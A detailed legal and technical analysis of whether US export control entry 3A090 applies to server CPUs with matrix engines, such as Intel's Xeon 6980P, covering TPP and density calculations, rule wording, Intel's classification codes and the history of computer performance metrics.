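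The 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons have their I/O circuits on the same dies as the cores, so BIS's answer on whole dies requires the exporter to count the area of those circuits. This is another reason to count the separate I/O dies in Xeon 6. Otherwise, moving I/O circuits to a separate die would raise a processor's performance density without changing its performance.

### How extra silicon can take a chip out of control

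BIS added performance density with small chips in mind, but for chips with a TPP between 2400 and 4800 it has the side effect that more silicon can mean less control. Such a chip falls under neither class if its die area is greater than:

TPP ÷ 1.6

The 6747P has a TPP of 2988 at the all-core turbo and 1,678 mm² of silicon, so it falls under 3A090.b. If Intel built a processor with the same TPP from the five dies of the 6900 series, its density would be 1.31 and it would not need a licence under 3A090. Both processors would give a buyer the same peak AI performance.

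In principle, a company could exploit this by adding silicon that does very little. The 8592+ would need another 375 mm² to bring its density at the all-core turbo below 1.6. Neither the definition nor BIS's answers require a logic die to be useful, so a cheap die made on an old FinFET process would work. But the company would have to redesign the package to fit the die, and BIS could object to an obvious workaround. Even under License Exception NAC, BIS reviews each notification for national security concerns and can require a licence application.

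Disabling cores is much easier, and Intel already does it for ordinary commercial reasons. Each disabled core lowers the TPP but leaves the die area unchanged. At 3.2 GHz, a five-die 6980P with 91 active cores would have a TPP of 4771 and fall under 3A090.b. With 69 active cores, the TPP would be 3618 and the density 1.59, which is just low enough to fall outside both classes.

Adding die area lowers a chip's performance density, but it does not exempt the chip from export controls once its TPP reaches 4800. China's LX2 reaches that level, as does the 256-core Diamond Rapids if each core's AMX rate stays the same.

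A processor with a TPP between 1600 and 2400 falls under 3A090.b only if its performance density is at least 3.2, which requires a very compact chip. At its boost clock, AMD's EPYC 9996 would reach that density only if it fit within 672 mm², or 2.6 mm² for each of its 256 cores, including cache and a share of the I/O circuits. Intel's 6980P uses 17.8 mm² per core. AMD's cores are smaller than Intel's, but the EPYC 9996 is very unlikely to be that compact.

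### Why a CPU's density is lower than a GPU's

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4992 and a die of about 826 mm². Its package also contains HBM and a passive interposer, neither of which counts. The performance density is:

4992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The A100's performance density is about twice the 6980P's at the all-core turbo, even though the A100 came out four years earlier and uses an older process. The 6980P has a higher TPP, but it uses nearly three times as much silicon.

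Most of that silicon is not used for matrix multiplication. xpu.pub estimates that an AMX unit takes up 12% of an Intel core, including the core's first two levels of cache. If such cores filled the 6980P's compute dies completely, the AMX units would occupy about 215 mm², or 9% of the total area. The true share is lower because the cores fill only part of those dies.

At 3.2 GHz, each Xeon core contributes 52.4 to TPP. To reach a performance density of 5.92, Intel would have to fit each core and its share of the remaining die area into less than 8.9 mm², half of what the 6980P uses. Doubling the speed of AMX would instead raise the density to 5.9 at the all-core turbo if the dies stayed the same size, but it would also raise TPP to 13,422, nearly three times the level at which density no longer matters.

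## Whether the rule's wording covers general-purpose processors

As written, 3A090 covers any CPU that reaches its thresholds, because it applies to integrated circuits with digital processing units and contains no exception for general-purpose processors. The main argument against this reading is that BIS doesn't list CPUs among the chips in Note 1 to 3A090 but does name them in 3A991.p, a less restrictive entry. BIS probably wasn't thinking of CPUs when it wrote 3A090, but it didn't exclude them.

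### Two lists of chips

In Note 1, BIS lists types of integrated circuit that fall under 3A090, including GPUs, tensor processing units (chips such as Google's, built mainly for matrix arithmetic), neural processors, co-processors, programmable logic devices and application-specific integrated circuits. The list does not mention CPUs. The list for 3A991.p includes several of the same types, as well as CPUs. CSET points out that BIS updated the two entries at the same time, so the difference is unlikely to be left over from an older text.

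The difference matters because a chip in 3A991.p normally needs no licence for China. Even at its base clock, a Xeon 6980P exceeds that entry's minimum by a factor of about 65. If only the listed types could fall under 3A090, a CPU would stay at the lower level of control however fast it became.

BIS also names general-purpose processors when it wants to restrict particular uses of them. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* gives examples of military uses of "general-purpose microprocessors", such as in cruise missiles and radar. An exporter could argue that BIS would have used similar words in 3A090 if it had meant to cover CPUs.

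However, 3A991.p covers a chip only if no other entry does, so the exporter has to rule out 3A090 first. The entry begins "Integrated circuits n.e.s.", short for "not elsewhere specified", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). When BIS created both entries in October 2022, no CPU came close to meeting the 3A090 test, so all fast CPUs fell under 3A991.p and it made sense to name them only there.

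Intel's 56-core Xeon 8480+, part of the 4th generation launched in January 2023, meets the 3A090.b limits that BIS introduced that October when it runs at its all-core turbo. CSET offers two explanations for why BIS omitted CPUs: it did not intend to control them, or it did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years. The second is plausible because Intel publishes no TPP, so the figure for the 8480+ has to be calculated. If it is correct, we can infer little from the omission about how BIS would want to treat a CPU that does reach the thresholds.

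### How BIS uses "include"

BIS introduces the list in Note 1 with the word "include", which American lawyers normally read as a sign that examples follow. Other notes in the same part of the control list support that reading. The January 2025 rule in the Federal Register reprints several of them:

| Entry | Wording of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.a.1, equipment for growing crystal layers | "includes" atomic layer epitaxy equipment | Gives an example |
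| 3B001.e, wafer-handling systems | "does not control" certain robotic systems | Excludes |
| 3B994, other chipmaking equipment | "limited to" equipment for volume production | Restricts |
| 3A090, Note 1 | "include" GPUs and other types | Disputed |
| 3A090, Note 2 | "does not apply" to certain chips outside data centres | Excludes |

The note to 3B001.a.1 is the best evidence that "includes" does not make a list exhaustive. The entry covers equipment that can deposit a layer of any material other than silicon to a certain uniformity. If "includes" closed the list, the entry would cover only atomic layer epitaxy equipment, and most of its description would be pointless. When BIS wants to narrow an entry, it uses a phrase such as "limited to" or "does not control", as it did in the next note to 3A090.

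The omission of CPUs means more in a long list than it would in a note with a single example. CPUs are also the most familiar type of processor, so BIS is unlikely to have left them out for lack of space. Their omission is good evidence that BIS had other chips in mind, but the list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't by itself exclude CPUs from the rule.

### "Integrated circuits" and "digital processing units"

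Without the list, the wording is broad. *Group A*, an unofficial copy of the control list's headings, gives 3A090's heading as "Integrated circuits as follows". Paragraphs .a and .b cover integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units that reach the thresholds. A central processing unit is a digital processing unit in the ordinary sense of the term.

The Commerce Department has treated processors as integrated circuits for decades. A 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 3* headed entry 3A001.a "General purpose integrated circuits". An amendment in the Federal Register (2002) allowed a licence exception for processors in 3A001.a.3 up to a certain speed. At that time, processors were one of several types of integrated circuit and were controlled by performance.

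Note 1 also suggests a broad meaning, because it refers to the examples under 3A001.a, which describe how a circuit is built. So BIS left CPUs out of one list but referred to another that includes "multichip" circuits, a category that covers the Xeon 6980P.

An exporter could reply that the types listed in Note 1 give "digital processing units" a narrower meaning. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase by what its examples have in common, and most of the listed chips are accelerators that work alongside a CPU. But the list also includes programmable logic devices, which customers can configure for almost any digital task, so not all the examples are specialised for AI.

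The rule might cover a Xeon even under the narrow meaning. Note 1 includes co-processors and accelerators, and Intel has described the part of AMX that does the multiplying as an accelerator engine. If that description is accepted, a Xeon would be an integrated circuit that contains one of the listed units. This argument is weaker than the one from the plain wording, because AMX cannot run without the core around it and Intel doesn't sell it separately.

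### What BIS wrote about CPUs in 2023

When BIS revised 3A090 in October 2023, it answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, which it grouped into 78 topics. Its summaries don't address whether a CPU can fall under 3A090. BIS mentions CPUs only in passing, and those passages suggest different answers.

One is a reply to a commenter who wanted BIS to exempt computers that contain a single 3A090 chip. BIS refused and compared 4A090 to an older entry for computers, 4A994. To classify a computer under 4A994, an exporter has to calculate the Adjusted Peak Performance of the computer's CPU, and BIS said the same analysis applies to 4A090. Taken literally, this would mean checking the CPU against the 3A090 thresholds. More likely, BIS only meant that a computer's classification has always depended on the chip inside.

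The other passage suggests that BIS regarded CPUs as separate from the chips covered by 3A090. In it, BIS asked for ideas on how to exempt products that could not be combined into large AI systems, and gave the example of a set of chips "including ECCN 3A090 AI accelerators, CPUs, and network interface cards". BIS attached the code only to the accelerators. The example fairly described an AI server in 2023, but BIS was not defining the scope of the entry.

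In reply to a question about appliances, BIS said that an item must be a general-purpose computer to fall under 4A090. It gave network security appliances and DNA sequencers as examples of products it does not classify there. It would be odd if being general-purpose exempted the processor inside such a computer from 3A090, although BIS was discussing only 4A090.

The case for exempting CPUs is somewhat stronger when it rests on the rule's purpose. BIS wrote that it had changed the thresholds to control chips for AI training, and it invited suggestions for limiting 3A090 to chips that raise concerns about training large systems. According to CSET, companies mainly use CPUs for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Exempting CPUs would therefore fit the rule's focus on training.

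But BIS has also described its aims more broadly. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) expressed concern about data processing and analysis in general, and about supercomputers. In 2023 BIS referred to China's "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment includes inference. China's LineShine supercomputer shows that CPUs with matrix engines can serve the purposes that concerned BIS.

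BIS also wanted a test that exporters could apply without guessing. Commenters had complained that the 2022 calculation was ambiguous, and BIS replaced it with what it called objective criteria. A CPU exemption that depended on BIS's unstated intentions would undermine that goal, because companies would have to decide when a processor stops being a CPU. LineShine's LX2 processor, for example, has features of both a CPU and an accelerator.

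### The exclusion for chips outside data centres

Of these notes, only Note 2 to 3A090 removes chips from the entry. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. BIS added the note so that the lower thresholds of 2023 would not gradually cover more consumer products.

A server CPU fails the test on both design and marketing. Intel and AMD build these processors with features that data centres need, such as many memory channels and links between processors in the same machine, and they advertise them to data-centre operators. The test applies to the product, so a particular buyer's plan to put the chip in an office or a factory makes no difference.

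Workstation processors are harder to classify. Intel has sold a 56-core workstation Xeon that uses the same dies as its 4th-generation server chips. Its TPP is below 4800 at any realistic clock speed, so its status depends on the data-centre condition. Intel markets it for workstations, but BIS could object that the dies were designed for data centres. BIS evidently found the condition vague, since it asked the public in 2023 how to define data-centre chips more specifically.

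Sales material can therefore decide the outcome. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) requires a company that notifies BIS under License Exception NAC to submit a data sheet or similar document showing the chip's design goal and how the company markets it. For the 6980P, both would be hard to dispute.

### A CPU with an encryption classification

The 2022 rule used a catch-all phrase to cover products under other control list entries, such as CPUs with encryption functions, if they met the 3A090 limits. Exporters complained that they could not tell which classification code to use. BIS replied that it had never intended to change a product's underlying classification, and replaced the phrase with the .z paragraphs.

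A Xeon in 5A992.c, the code for mass-market encryption products, therefore moves to 5A992.z if it reaches the 3A090 limits and Note 2 doesn't exclude it. A digit after the "z" shows the class. In its January 2025 rule, BIS grouped 5A992.z.1 with 3A090.a, so the 6980P would belong in 5A992.z.1 if the all-core turbo counts.

The .z wording further weakens the argument from Note 1. The .z paragraphs cover items that meet or exceed the "performance parameters" of 3A090 or 4A090. For 3A090, those parameters are TPP and performance density, not the list of chip types. So a CPU with an encryption classification could fall under 5A992.z even if no CPU could ever be a 3A090 chip. BIS also wrote in 2023 that the encryption category applies to general-purpose computing equipment with encryption functions.

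An answer in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (June 2026) suggests a different view, describing .z items as products "containing" 3A090.a chips. If a .z item has to contain a 3A090 chip, the exporter must again ask whether a CPU can be one. But BIS was only explaining which products its enforcement guidance covered, and the wording of the control list carries more weight than a passing description.

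A .z code adds the regional stability control to the controls that already applied to the product. The 2023 rule accidentally removed some of those existing controls, which would have made certain powerful computers easier to sell to many countries than weaker ones. BIS restored them in April 2024. To use NAC for a CPU in 5A002, the stricter encryption entry, a company must also meet the conditions of the separate licence exception for encryption products.

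Exporters must also enter ".z" at the start of the product description in their electronic export filing and show the classification on the commercial invoice. A distributor that received a Xeon under 5A992.z would therefore learn from the invoice that the AI chip controls apply.

### CSET's survey of AI chips

CSET published its study of the question in August 2024. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love wrote it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say*. They examined more than 900 AI chip products, a category they defined broadly enough to include processor designs for licensing and boards with several chips. They prioritized checking products with a TPP of at least 1600.

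The researchers assessed each product on three criteria: its TPP, its performance density and whether the company designed or marketed it for data centres. They relied on data sheets and news articles. They could not calculate the performance density of some chips because they could not find the die area.

For most CPUs, CSET had to calculate TPP from operations per cycle, core count and clock speed. It used the all-core boost clock where it could find one and the base clock otherwise. It assumed that cooling was adequate and that all data were already in the core's registers.

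The study found 17 CPUs that appeared to be controlled:

| Processors | Number | Apparent treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 13 | Eligible for NAC |
| Tachyum Prodigy | 3 | Full licence |
| Tesla D1 | 1 | Full licence |

The result for the Xeons depends on the clock speed used.

The four chips in the stricter group had little practical importance for exports. Prodigy is a server processor from the start-up Tachyum, with a large matrix unit in each core. CSET cited it, along with the 5th-generation Xeons, as evidence that such chips had reached volume production in 2024. But Tachyum had not delivered Prodigy by November 2025, when it announced a redesign for a 2-nanometre process. Tesla built the D1 for its own AI supercomputer and doesn't sell it as a server CPU. Tesla rates the D1 at 362 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 5792. With its many small cores, the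 chip is closer to an AI accelerator than to a Xeon.

In August 2024, no server CPU that a Chinese company could order appeared to need a full licence. That changed a month later, when Intel launched the 6980P, which falls under 3A090.a by CSET's method. The study had predicted that more CPUs would cross the thresholds in the coming years.

CSET concluded that BIS had probably not intended to control CPUs, but that the regulation as written would require a licence for a CPU above the thresholds. It advised companies to seek legal advice rather than rely on its table for compliance. Feldgoise and Dohmen disclosed that they consulted for the law firm Covington on semiconductor policy.

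### The case for and against an exemption

CSET did not recommend for or against exempting CPUs. Its main argument against an exemption was that China would get more chips for running AI models. Alibaba Cloud was already advertising 5th-generation Xeons as an alternative to AI chips, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. If Chinese companies did the same, they could use the freed GPUs to train new models.

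How much China would gain is uncertain, because TPP probably overstates the value of a CPU for this work. A 6980P at its all-core turbo has a TPP about a third higher than that of Nvidia's A100. But the speed of generating text for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 6980P has less than half as much as an 80 GB A100.

CSET argued for an exemption because control would be costly and have limited effect. It expected Intel and AMD to quickly release versions for China without the matrix hardware. In 2021, Intel had similarly disabled a vector extension in its Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (low-level software in the processor) and later permanently in the hardware. A 6980P without AMX would have a TPP of about 839 at its all-core turbo, counting only the vector units, so the AI chip controls would not apply to it, whatever its die area.

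Such versions would also protect the companies' sales, because a Chinese customer that doesn't use AMX would lose little by buying one. This weakens CSET's other argument, that controls could cost the companies considerable revenue. China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, but that figure covers the whole company, including laptop and desktop processors.

The revenue argument therefore depends mostly on how Chinese buyers would react. CSET thought that even narrow controls would make them fear losing access to American CPUs in general and turn to domestic suppliers such as Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head and Huawei's HiSilicon. Those companies would then have more money to improve their designs. This could happen even if Intel offered a compliant chip, but CSET did not estimate how many buyers would switch.

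### CSET's recommendations and what followed

CSET wanted BIS to make three changes if it decided to keep CPUs under control. The first was to give chip factories a warning sign that did not depend on HBM. Since 2023, BIS had told factories to investigate an order if the chip had both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Very few CPUs use HBM, so a factory could miss a controlled CPU.

BIS introduced a stricter test in January 2025, although it didn't mention CPUs as the reason. It told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A company could overcome the presumption in one of two main ways:

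- The chip's designer had BIS's approval, or belonged to a category of authorised designers from certain countries.
- The factory, or a packaging company approved by BIS, confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS made no exception for general-purpose processors when it explained the presumption. Designers headquartered in China could not obtain approval, so a foundry would have to treat a large Chinese server CPU as a 3A090.a chip even if its TPP were far below 1600. The rule changed little for Intel's Xeons and AMD's EPYCs because both companies were on the first list of approved designers, and BIS accepts an approved designer's own figures for TPP and performance density.

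CSET's second recommendation was a standard method for calculating the TOPS of a CPU. In 2023, BIS discussed a similar idea, a practitioner's guide, with its technical advisory committee, but decided to simplify the text of 3A090 instead. The simplified text did not settle which clock speed to use.

The third recommendation was to review the controls on processor designs and instruction sets. Most AI chips use an instruction set that their designer created, whereas CPU makers depend heavily on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or suppliers of RISC-V designs. CSET warned that a Chinese company could license this technology and build a CPU that it would not be allowed to buy. Controls on licences would be less effective against companies that no longer need them, such as Loongson, which has its own instruction set. RISC-V is an open standard that anyone can implement without a licence, although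 some companies sell ready-made RISC-V cores.

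## How Intel, AMD and Arm classify and sell their server CPUs

Intel lists its two largest Xeons with AMX, the 6980P and 6979P, under an ordinary encryption code that normally allows sales to China without a licence. It does not publish a TPP for either processor or explain why the AI chip controls would not apply. Calculating TPP at the base clock would not justify the code, because both processors would still fall under 3A090.b by the die-area estimates. Intel most likely treats CPUs as outside 3A090, but it has not confirmed this. AMD's and Arm's server CPUs fall below the 3A090 limits, so they do not raise the same question.

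### Intel's code for the 6980P and 6979P

Intel classifies the 6980P as 5A992.C and enters "740.17B1" in a field labelled CCATS. Intel gives the same two entries for the 6979P.

5A992.c is the code for mass-market encryption products. BIS explains that some products move from 5A002, the stricter encryption entry, to 5A992.c because of how companies sell them. A high price does not disqualify a product, so Intel's 6980P can qualify at its recommended price of $13,955. BIS controls 5A992.c products only for anti-terrorism reasons. A processor that met the 3A090 limits would belong under 5A992.z instead.

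Intel adds its own letters to some codes. It defines "c" as approved for the US mass market, and capitalizing the letter makes no difference.

Intel's glossary defines a CCATS (Commodity Classification Automated Tracking System) as a number that BIS assigns to a classified product. Intel's *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) gives the number G077159 for several older desktop chips, including the Core i5-8400 and Core i7-8700.

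For the 6980P, Intel cites Section 740.17(b)(1) of the regulations instead of a number. Section 740.17 sets out License Exception ENC, which is for encryption products, and paragraph (b)(1) covers products that exporters can classify without asking BIS. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, a company that classifies its own products has to file an annual report. Mass-market products don't need the exception, but BIS keeps the filing rules for both groups in the same paragraph.

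"740.17B1" therefore suggests that Intel classified the 6980P itself, and is not evidence that BIS has ruled on the processor's TPP. A number like G077159 would not prove much about TPP either, because it appears in a report on encryption and covers several different chips.

BIS would not learn a product's TPP from the annual report. The company has to state each product's name, model, manufacturer, ECCN and type, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations. The company chooses the ECCN from five codes without subparagraphs, so BIS could not tell from the code whether a product is 5A992.c or 5A992.z.

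### What a distributor can learn from Intel

Intel does not guarantee its classification codes. It calls its classification search tool "strictly a recommendation to the user" and tells companies on its product pages that they are responsible for determining the correct classification.

A distributor has some protection for encryption because BIS allows exporters to rely on the producer's own classification of a product under paragraph (b)(1). That permission is part of the encryption exception and does not extend to the 3A090 limits.

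To check the 6980P, a distributor would have to ask Intel for the die area and the highest all-core clock under AMX. Intel might decline, because its stated policy is to provide only a product's ECCN and CCATS.

If the distributor decided that it needed a licence, it would have to attach a purchase order or similar contract to its application, and BIS would generally limit the licence to the quantity ordered, according to the August 2026 version of the rules on CustomsMobile. These conditions suit a large sale to one data-centre operator but would be awkward for a distributor that sells processors from stock to many small buyers.

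### The export figures that Intel and AMD publish

Intel publishes export figures for its processors in a set of files. It says the files contain GFLOPS and Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) values, and does not mention TPP. Intel updates the Xeon file regularly. Revision 8 dates from its February 2026 update and revision 9 from September.

Intel's GFLOPS figures help exporters apply a different rule, on sales of general-purpose microprocessors for military use. That rule covers processors with a speed of at least 5 GFLOPS and an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. A 6980P at its base clock can perform about 8,192 GFLOPS on 64-bit numbers:

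128 cores × 32 operations × 2.0 GHz = 8,192 GFLOPS

It exceeds the minimum by a factor of more than 1,600, so the choice of clock makes no difference there.

AMD published the first edition of its equivalent document for EPYC processors in April 2026. It covers nine groups, from the 7001 series to the 9005 series, and gives an APP value for each model, but no TPP or ECCN. AMD has little reason to provide a TPP for these models, because each has a TPP below 1600. The document predates the EPYC 9996, which could exceed 1600.

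AMD does not seem to have checked the document closely. In the table for the 7002 series, the 8-core EPYC 7262 has the same APP as the 64-core 7702, at 1.0291, while the 64-core 7742 has an APP of only 0.5146. At the 7742's maximum boost clock of 3.4 GHz, the formula gives:

0.3 × 64 × 16 × 3.4 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0445

AMD lists exactly that value for the 16-core 7302. Someone apparently sorted the values without sorting the models to match. The mistake doesn't affect licensing, but it and the apparent errors in Intel's older GFLOPS values are reasons not to rely too heavily on any single entry in a manufacturer's export data.

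### Intel's and AMD's sales in China

Intel and AMD both sell server CPUs in China, and in 2026 demand exceeded supply. TechNode's *Intel and AMD sign longer-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report from July, describes purchase commitments of about one year and says some customers were discussing two years or more. One source told Reuters that prices for some products had risen by more than 10% in a month. James's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) puts the total increase at over 40% and reports that the agreements guarantee volumes but not prices.

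These commitments suggest that neither company expects export controls to interrupt its main server business in China soon. They are weak evidence about the 6980P, because the reports don't specify models. Many Xeons have fewer cores or no AMX, and AMD's EPYCs have no matrix engine. A company could also sign a long-term deal for a controlled processor, because BIS accepts purchase orders that are conditional on its approving the licence.

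There is better evidence for the 5th-generation Xeons. CSET noted that Alibaba Cloud was already advertising them in 2024. The largest, the 8592+, falls under 3A090.b at most, so Intel could have sold it to China under License Exception NAC. Finding a 5th-generation Xeon in a Chinese data centre would therefore not show that anyone broke the rules. Nor would finding a 6980P, because Intel could have obtained a licence, and BIS does not publish the licences it grants to individual companies.

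### Arm's plan to sell finished chips

Arm has been more open about its plans. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, told China Daily that he expected demand for the 136-core AGI CPU to be "just as strong in China" as elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware. Haas said Arm could not yet name any customers there.

Arm cannot license the processor's Neoverse V3 cores to Chinese chip designers. A license would give a Chinese company the design, which it could use to build its own processors. Selling a finished chip does not transfer the design, so the chip's export treatment depends mainly on its performance. A reader of the article commented that a government can stop chip sales at any time, but a company that already has a design could keep using it.

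The AGI CPU's TPP is at most about 1031, well below 1600, so Arm does not need a low clock speed or a narrow reading of the rule to stay under the threshold. BIS applies the thresholds to each chip, so the result is the same however many a customer buys. Arm and Supermicro have developed a liquid-cooled system with 336 of these processors, which would have a combined TPP of up to about 346,000, roughly that of 69 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Chinese buyers could use such systems to build supercomputers, which are subject to separate controls.

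### How Intel has handled its AI accelerators

Intel has treated its Gaudi accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, very differently from its Xeons. In 2024 it planned two versions of Gaudi 3 for China, the HL-328 and the HL-388. TechNode's *Intel reveals modified for China Gaudi 3 AI chips* (2024) reported that complying with US rules might require cutting AI performance by about 92%. If Intel was aiming for a TPP just below 2400, that would put the full chip's TPP at about 30,000.

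So Intel knew how to apply the 2023 thresholds and was willing to design products with them in mind. It does not appear to have announced a comparable Xeon for the Chinese market with AMX disabled or fewer cores. Cost alone does not easily explain this, because Intel can disable AMX or some of the cores without making a new die.

In April 2025 Intel told Chinese customers that some of its AI processors now needed an export licence. The Star's *Intel will need licence to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) reported this a day after Nvidia warned that restrictions on its China chip would cost it $5.5 billion. Global Trade Alert's *Government imposes license requirement to Intel's exports of certain AI chips* still lists the requirement as in force.

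The new limits concerned bandwidth, not TPP. According to The Sun's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a chip needed a licence if it reached any of three values:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output (I/O) bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

Gaudi far exceeds these limits. The 6980P's memory bandwidth is about 845 GB/s, which is below the memory bandwidth limit. Whether it reaches the other limits depends on how one counts I/O. It has 96 PCIe 5.0 lanes for devices such as GPUs and drives, and six links to other processors. Each PCIe lane carries about 4 GB/s in each direction, and each processor link about 72 GB/s.

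| What counts as I/O | I/O bandwidth (GB/s) | With memory (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, one direction | 384 | 1,229 |
| PCIe, both directions | 768 | 1,613 |
| PCIe and processor links, one direction | 816 | 1,661 |
| PCIe and processor links, both directions | 1,632 | 2,477 |

The 6980P exceeds a limit only under the broadest way of counting bandwidth. That count is plausible because BIS added up both directions in its original 2022 test for AI chips. However, the news reports describe the requirement as applying to AI processors and mention only Gaudi among Intel's products. Intel has also kept the 6980P under 5A992.C since then, so it evidently does not think the bandwidth limits change the processor's export classification.

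### Possible reasons for Intel's code

Intel may have calculated the TPP differently and arrived at a result outside both classes. The table shows some calculations that would give such a result, using the estimated die area of 2,276 mm² except where stated. The base clock is included for comparison.

| Assumption | 6980P: TPP and density | 6979P: TPP and density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base clock | 4194 and 1.84 | 4129 and 1.81 | 3A090.b |
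| Clock one third below base | 2796 and 1.23 | 2753 and 1.21 | Neither |
| Base clock, dies 20% larger than estimated | 4194 and 1.54 | 4129 and 1.51 | Neither |
| All-core turbo, each MAC counted as one operation | 3355 and 1.47 | 3146 and 1.38 | Neither |

A clock one third below base has a precedent in Intel's GFLOPS value for the Xeon 8160, but for TPP it would be defensible only if AMX could not run faster on all cores. The dies could also be larger than estimated, since outsiders don't have exact sizes. At the base clock, the 6980P would fall outside 3A090.b if its dies were just over 15% larger than estimated, but Intel would still have to justify using that clock. Counting each MAC as one operation would be a mistake. Intel has published nothing that shows it used any of these methods.

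Intel may take the view that 3A090 does not cover CPUs. That would explain the contrast with Gaudi, and why Intel gives a 128-core server processor with AMX the same code it gave desktop chips in 2018. Intel could point to Note 1 to 3A090, which does not list CPUs. In its October 2026 product presentation, Intel describes AI agents as planning and reasoning mainly on GPUs, while the CPU manages the work and runs software tools.

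But in the same presentation, Intel calls Xeon 6 the "best CPU for AI" and gives AMX as a reason. Intel has not publicly argued that CPUs are exempt, and the wording of 5A992.z counts against that reading.

**Private advice from BIS.** Besides a formal classification, a company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence. BIS treats both as confidential, so Intel could have received an answer without outsiders knowing. The CCATS field is some evidence against a formal classification, because Intel would normally have a number to put there, but it doesn't rule out an advisory opinion or an informal conversation or make either less likely.

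**Intel may have copied its usual Xeon code to the 6980P without checking the new limits.** The code cannot be left over from before the .z paragraphs existed, because BIS created them in October 2023 and Intel launched the 6980P in 2024. Intel's compliance page does seem out of date, since it explains the suffix "c" by reference to section 742.15, while BIS's current guidance places the conditions for mass-market products in section 740.17. But Intel revised its Xeon export figures twice in 2026, so it does maintain export data for these processors.

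Intel's shipping documents could help to distinguish between these explanations. If its invoices for the 6980P list 5A992.z, the website is out of date and Intel already applies the AI chip controls. If they list 5A992.c, Intel uses that code in practice, and the remaining explanations are a different calculation, an exemption for CPUs, advice from BIS or an oversight.

An exemption for CPUs fits the public evidence best, because it explains both the uniform code and the different treatment of Gaudi without requiring an unusually low clock speed or an undisclosed ruling. But the evidence is circumstantial, and an uncorrected template would produce the same listing. Neither explanation is evidence that Intel has exported a processor without a required licence.

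## How the Commerce Department has controlled CPUs

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of CPUs for decades, usually because of the computer they would go into, the buyer or the intended use. Until 2006 it scored computers with a formula that included arithmetic on short numbers, which it dropped partly because the formula overrated cheap processors. TPP also counts arithmetic on short numbers. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry, including a CPU, is a 3A090.a chip. The bureau has not publicly stated whether a finished CPU can fall under 3A090 because of its TPP.

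### Composite Theoretical Performance

For more than a decade before 2006, exporters rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They took the rate at which each processor could perform operations, adjusted it for the length of the numbers, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The adjustment gave each operation a weight:

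Weight = 1/3 + word length in bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, and an 8-bit operation had a weight of about 0.42. A processor that could do eight 8-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore scored more than three times as high on 8-bit operations as on 64-bit ones.

In the late 1990s, chipmakers added instructions of this kind to ordinary desktop processors to speed up video and sound. In 1999, these instructions helped push Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, over the export limit then in force for many countries, and Apple advertised the fact. The government raised the limit a few months later.

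BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives two reasons why the government dropped CTP. Multimedia instructions had become universal in low-cost processors, and counting them overstated those processors' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. CTP also did not distinguish clusters of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, which BIS considered more important for national security.

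The government considered simpler replacements, such as counting the processors in a computer, and more complicated ones, such as including the speed of the memory and of the links between processors. BIS found that all the alternatives suggested since 1999 either were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. It settled on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which leaves out calculations on short numbers and gives more weight to vector processors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed to the change in December 2005.

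### What TPP brought back

The table compares how much one operation counts under each measure, relative to an operation on 64-bit numbers. For APP, it omits the separate weight for processor type.

| Word length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 16 bits | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TPP gives short numbers less weight than CTP did, but matrix engines process them so quickly that they still dominate the score. A Xeon 6980P core contributes 2.048 TPP per gigahertz on 64-bit numbers and 16.384 on short numbers with AMX. Counting short numbers therefore raises the processor's score eightfold, four times the distortion that BIS objected to in 2006.

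CTP was supposed to measure a computer's value for scientific work such as simulating weapons, which mostly needs 64-bit numbers. TPP is meant to measure AI performance, so it has to include operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which AI models run well on.

BIS's other complaint about CTP applies more directly to TPP, which treats an operation on a CPU as equal to one on a GPU, although a GPU has far more memory bandwidth to supply its arithmetic units with data. BIS chose the APP weight of 0.3 as a rough estimate of how non-vector machines performed relative to vector machines in practice. If it gave CPUs the same weight in the TPP formula, the 6980P would have a TPP of 2013 at its all-core turbo and a performance density of 0.88, which would put it outside both classes of 3A090.

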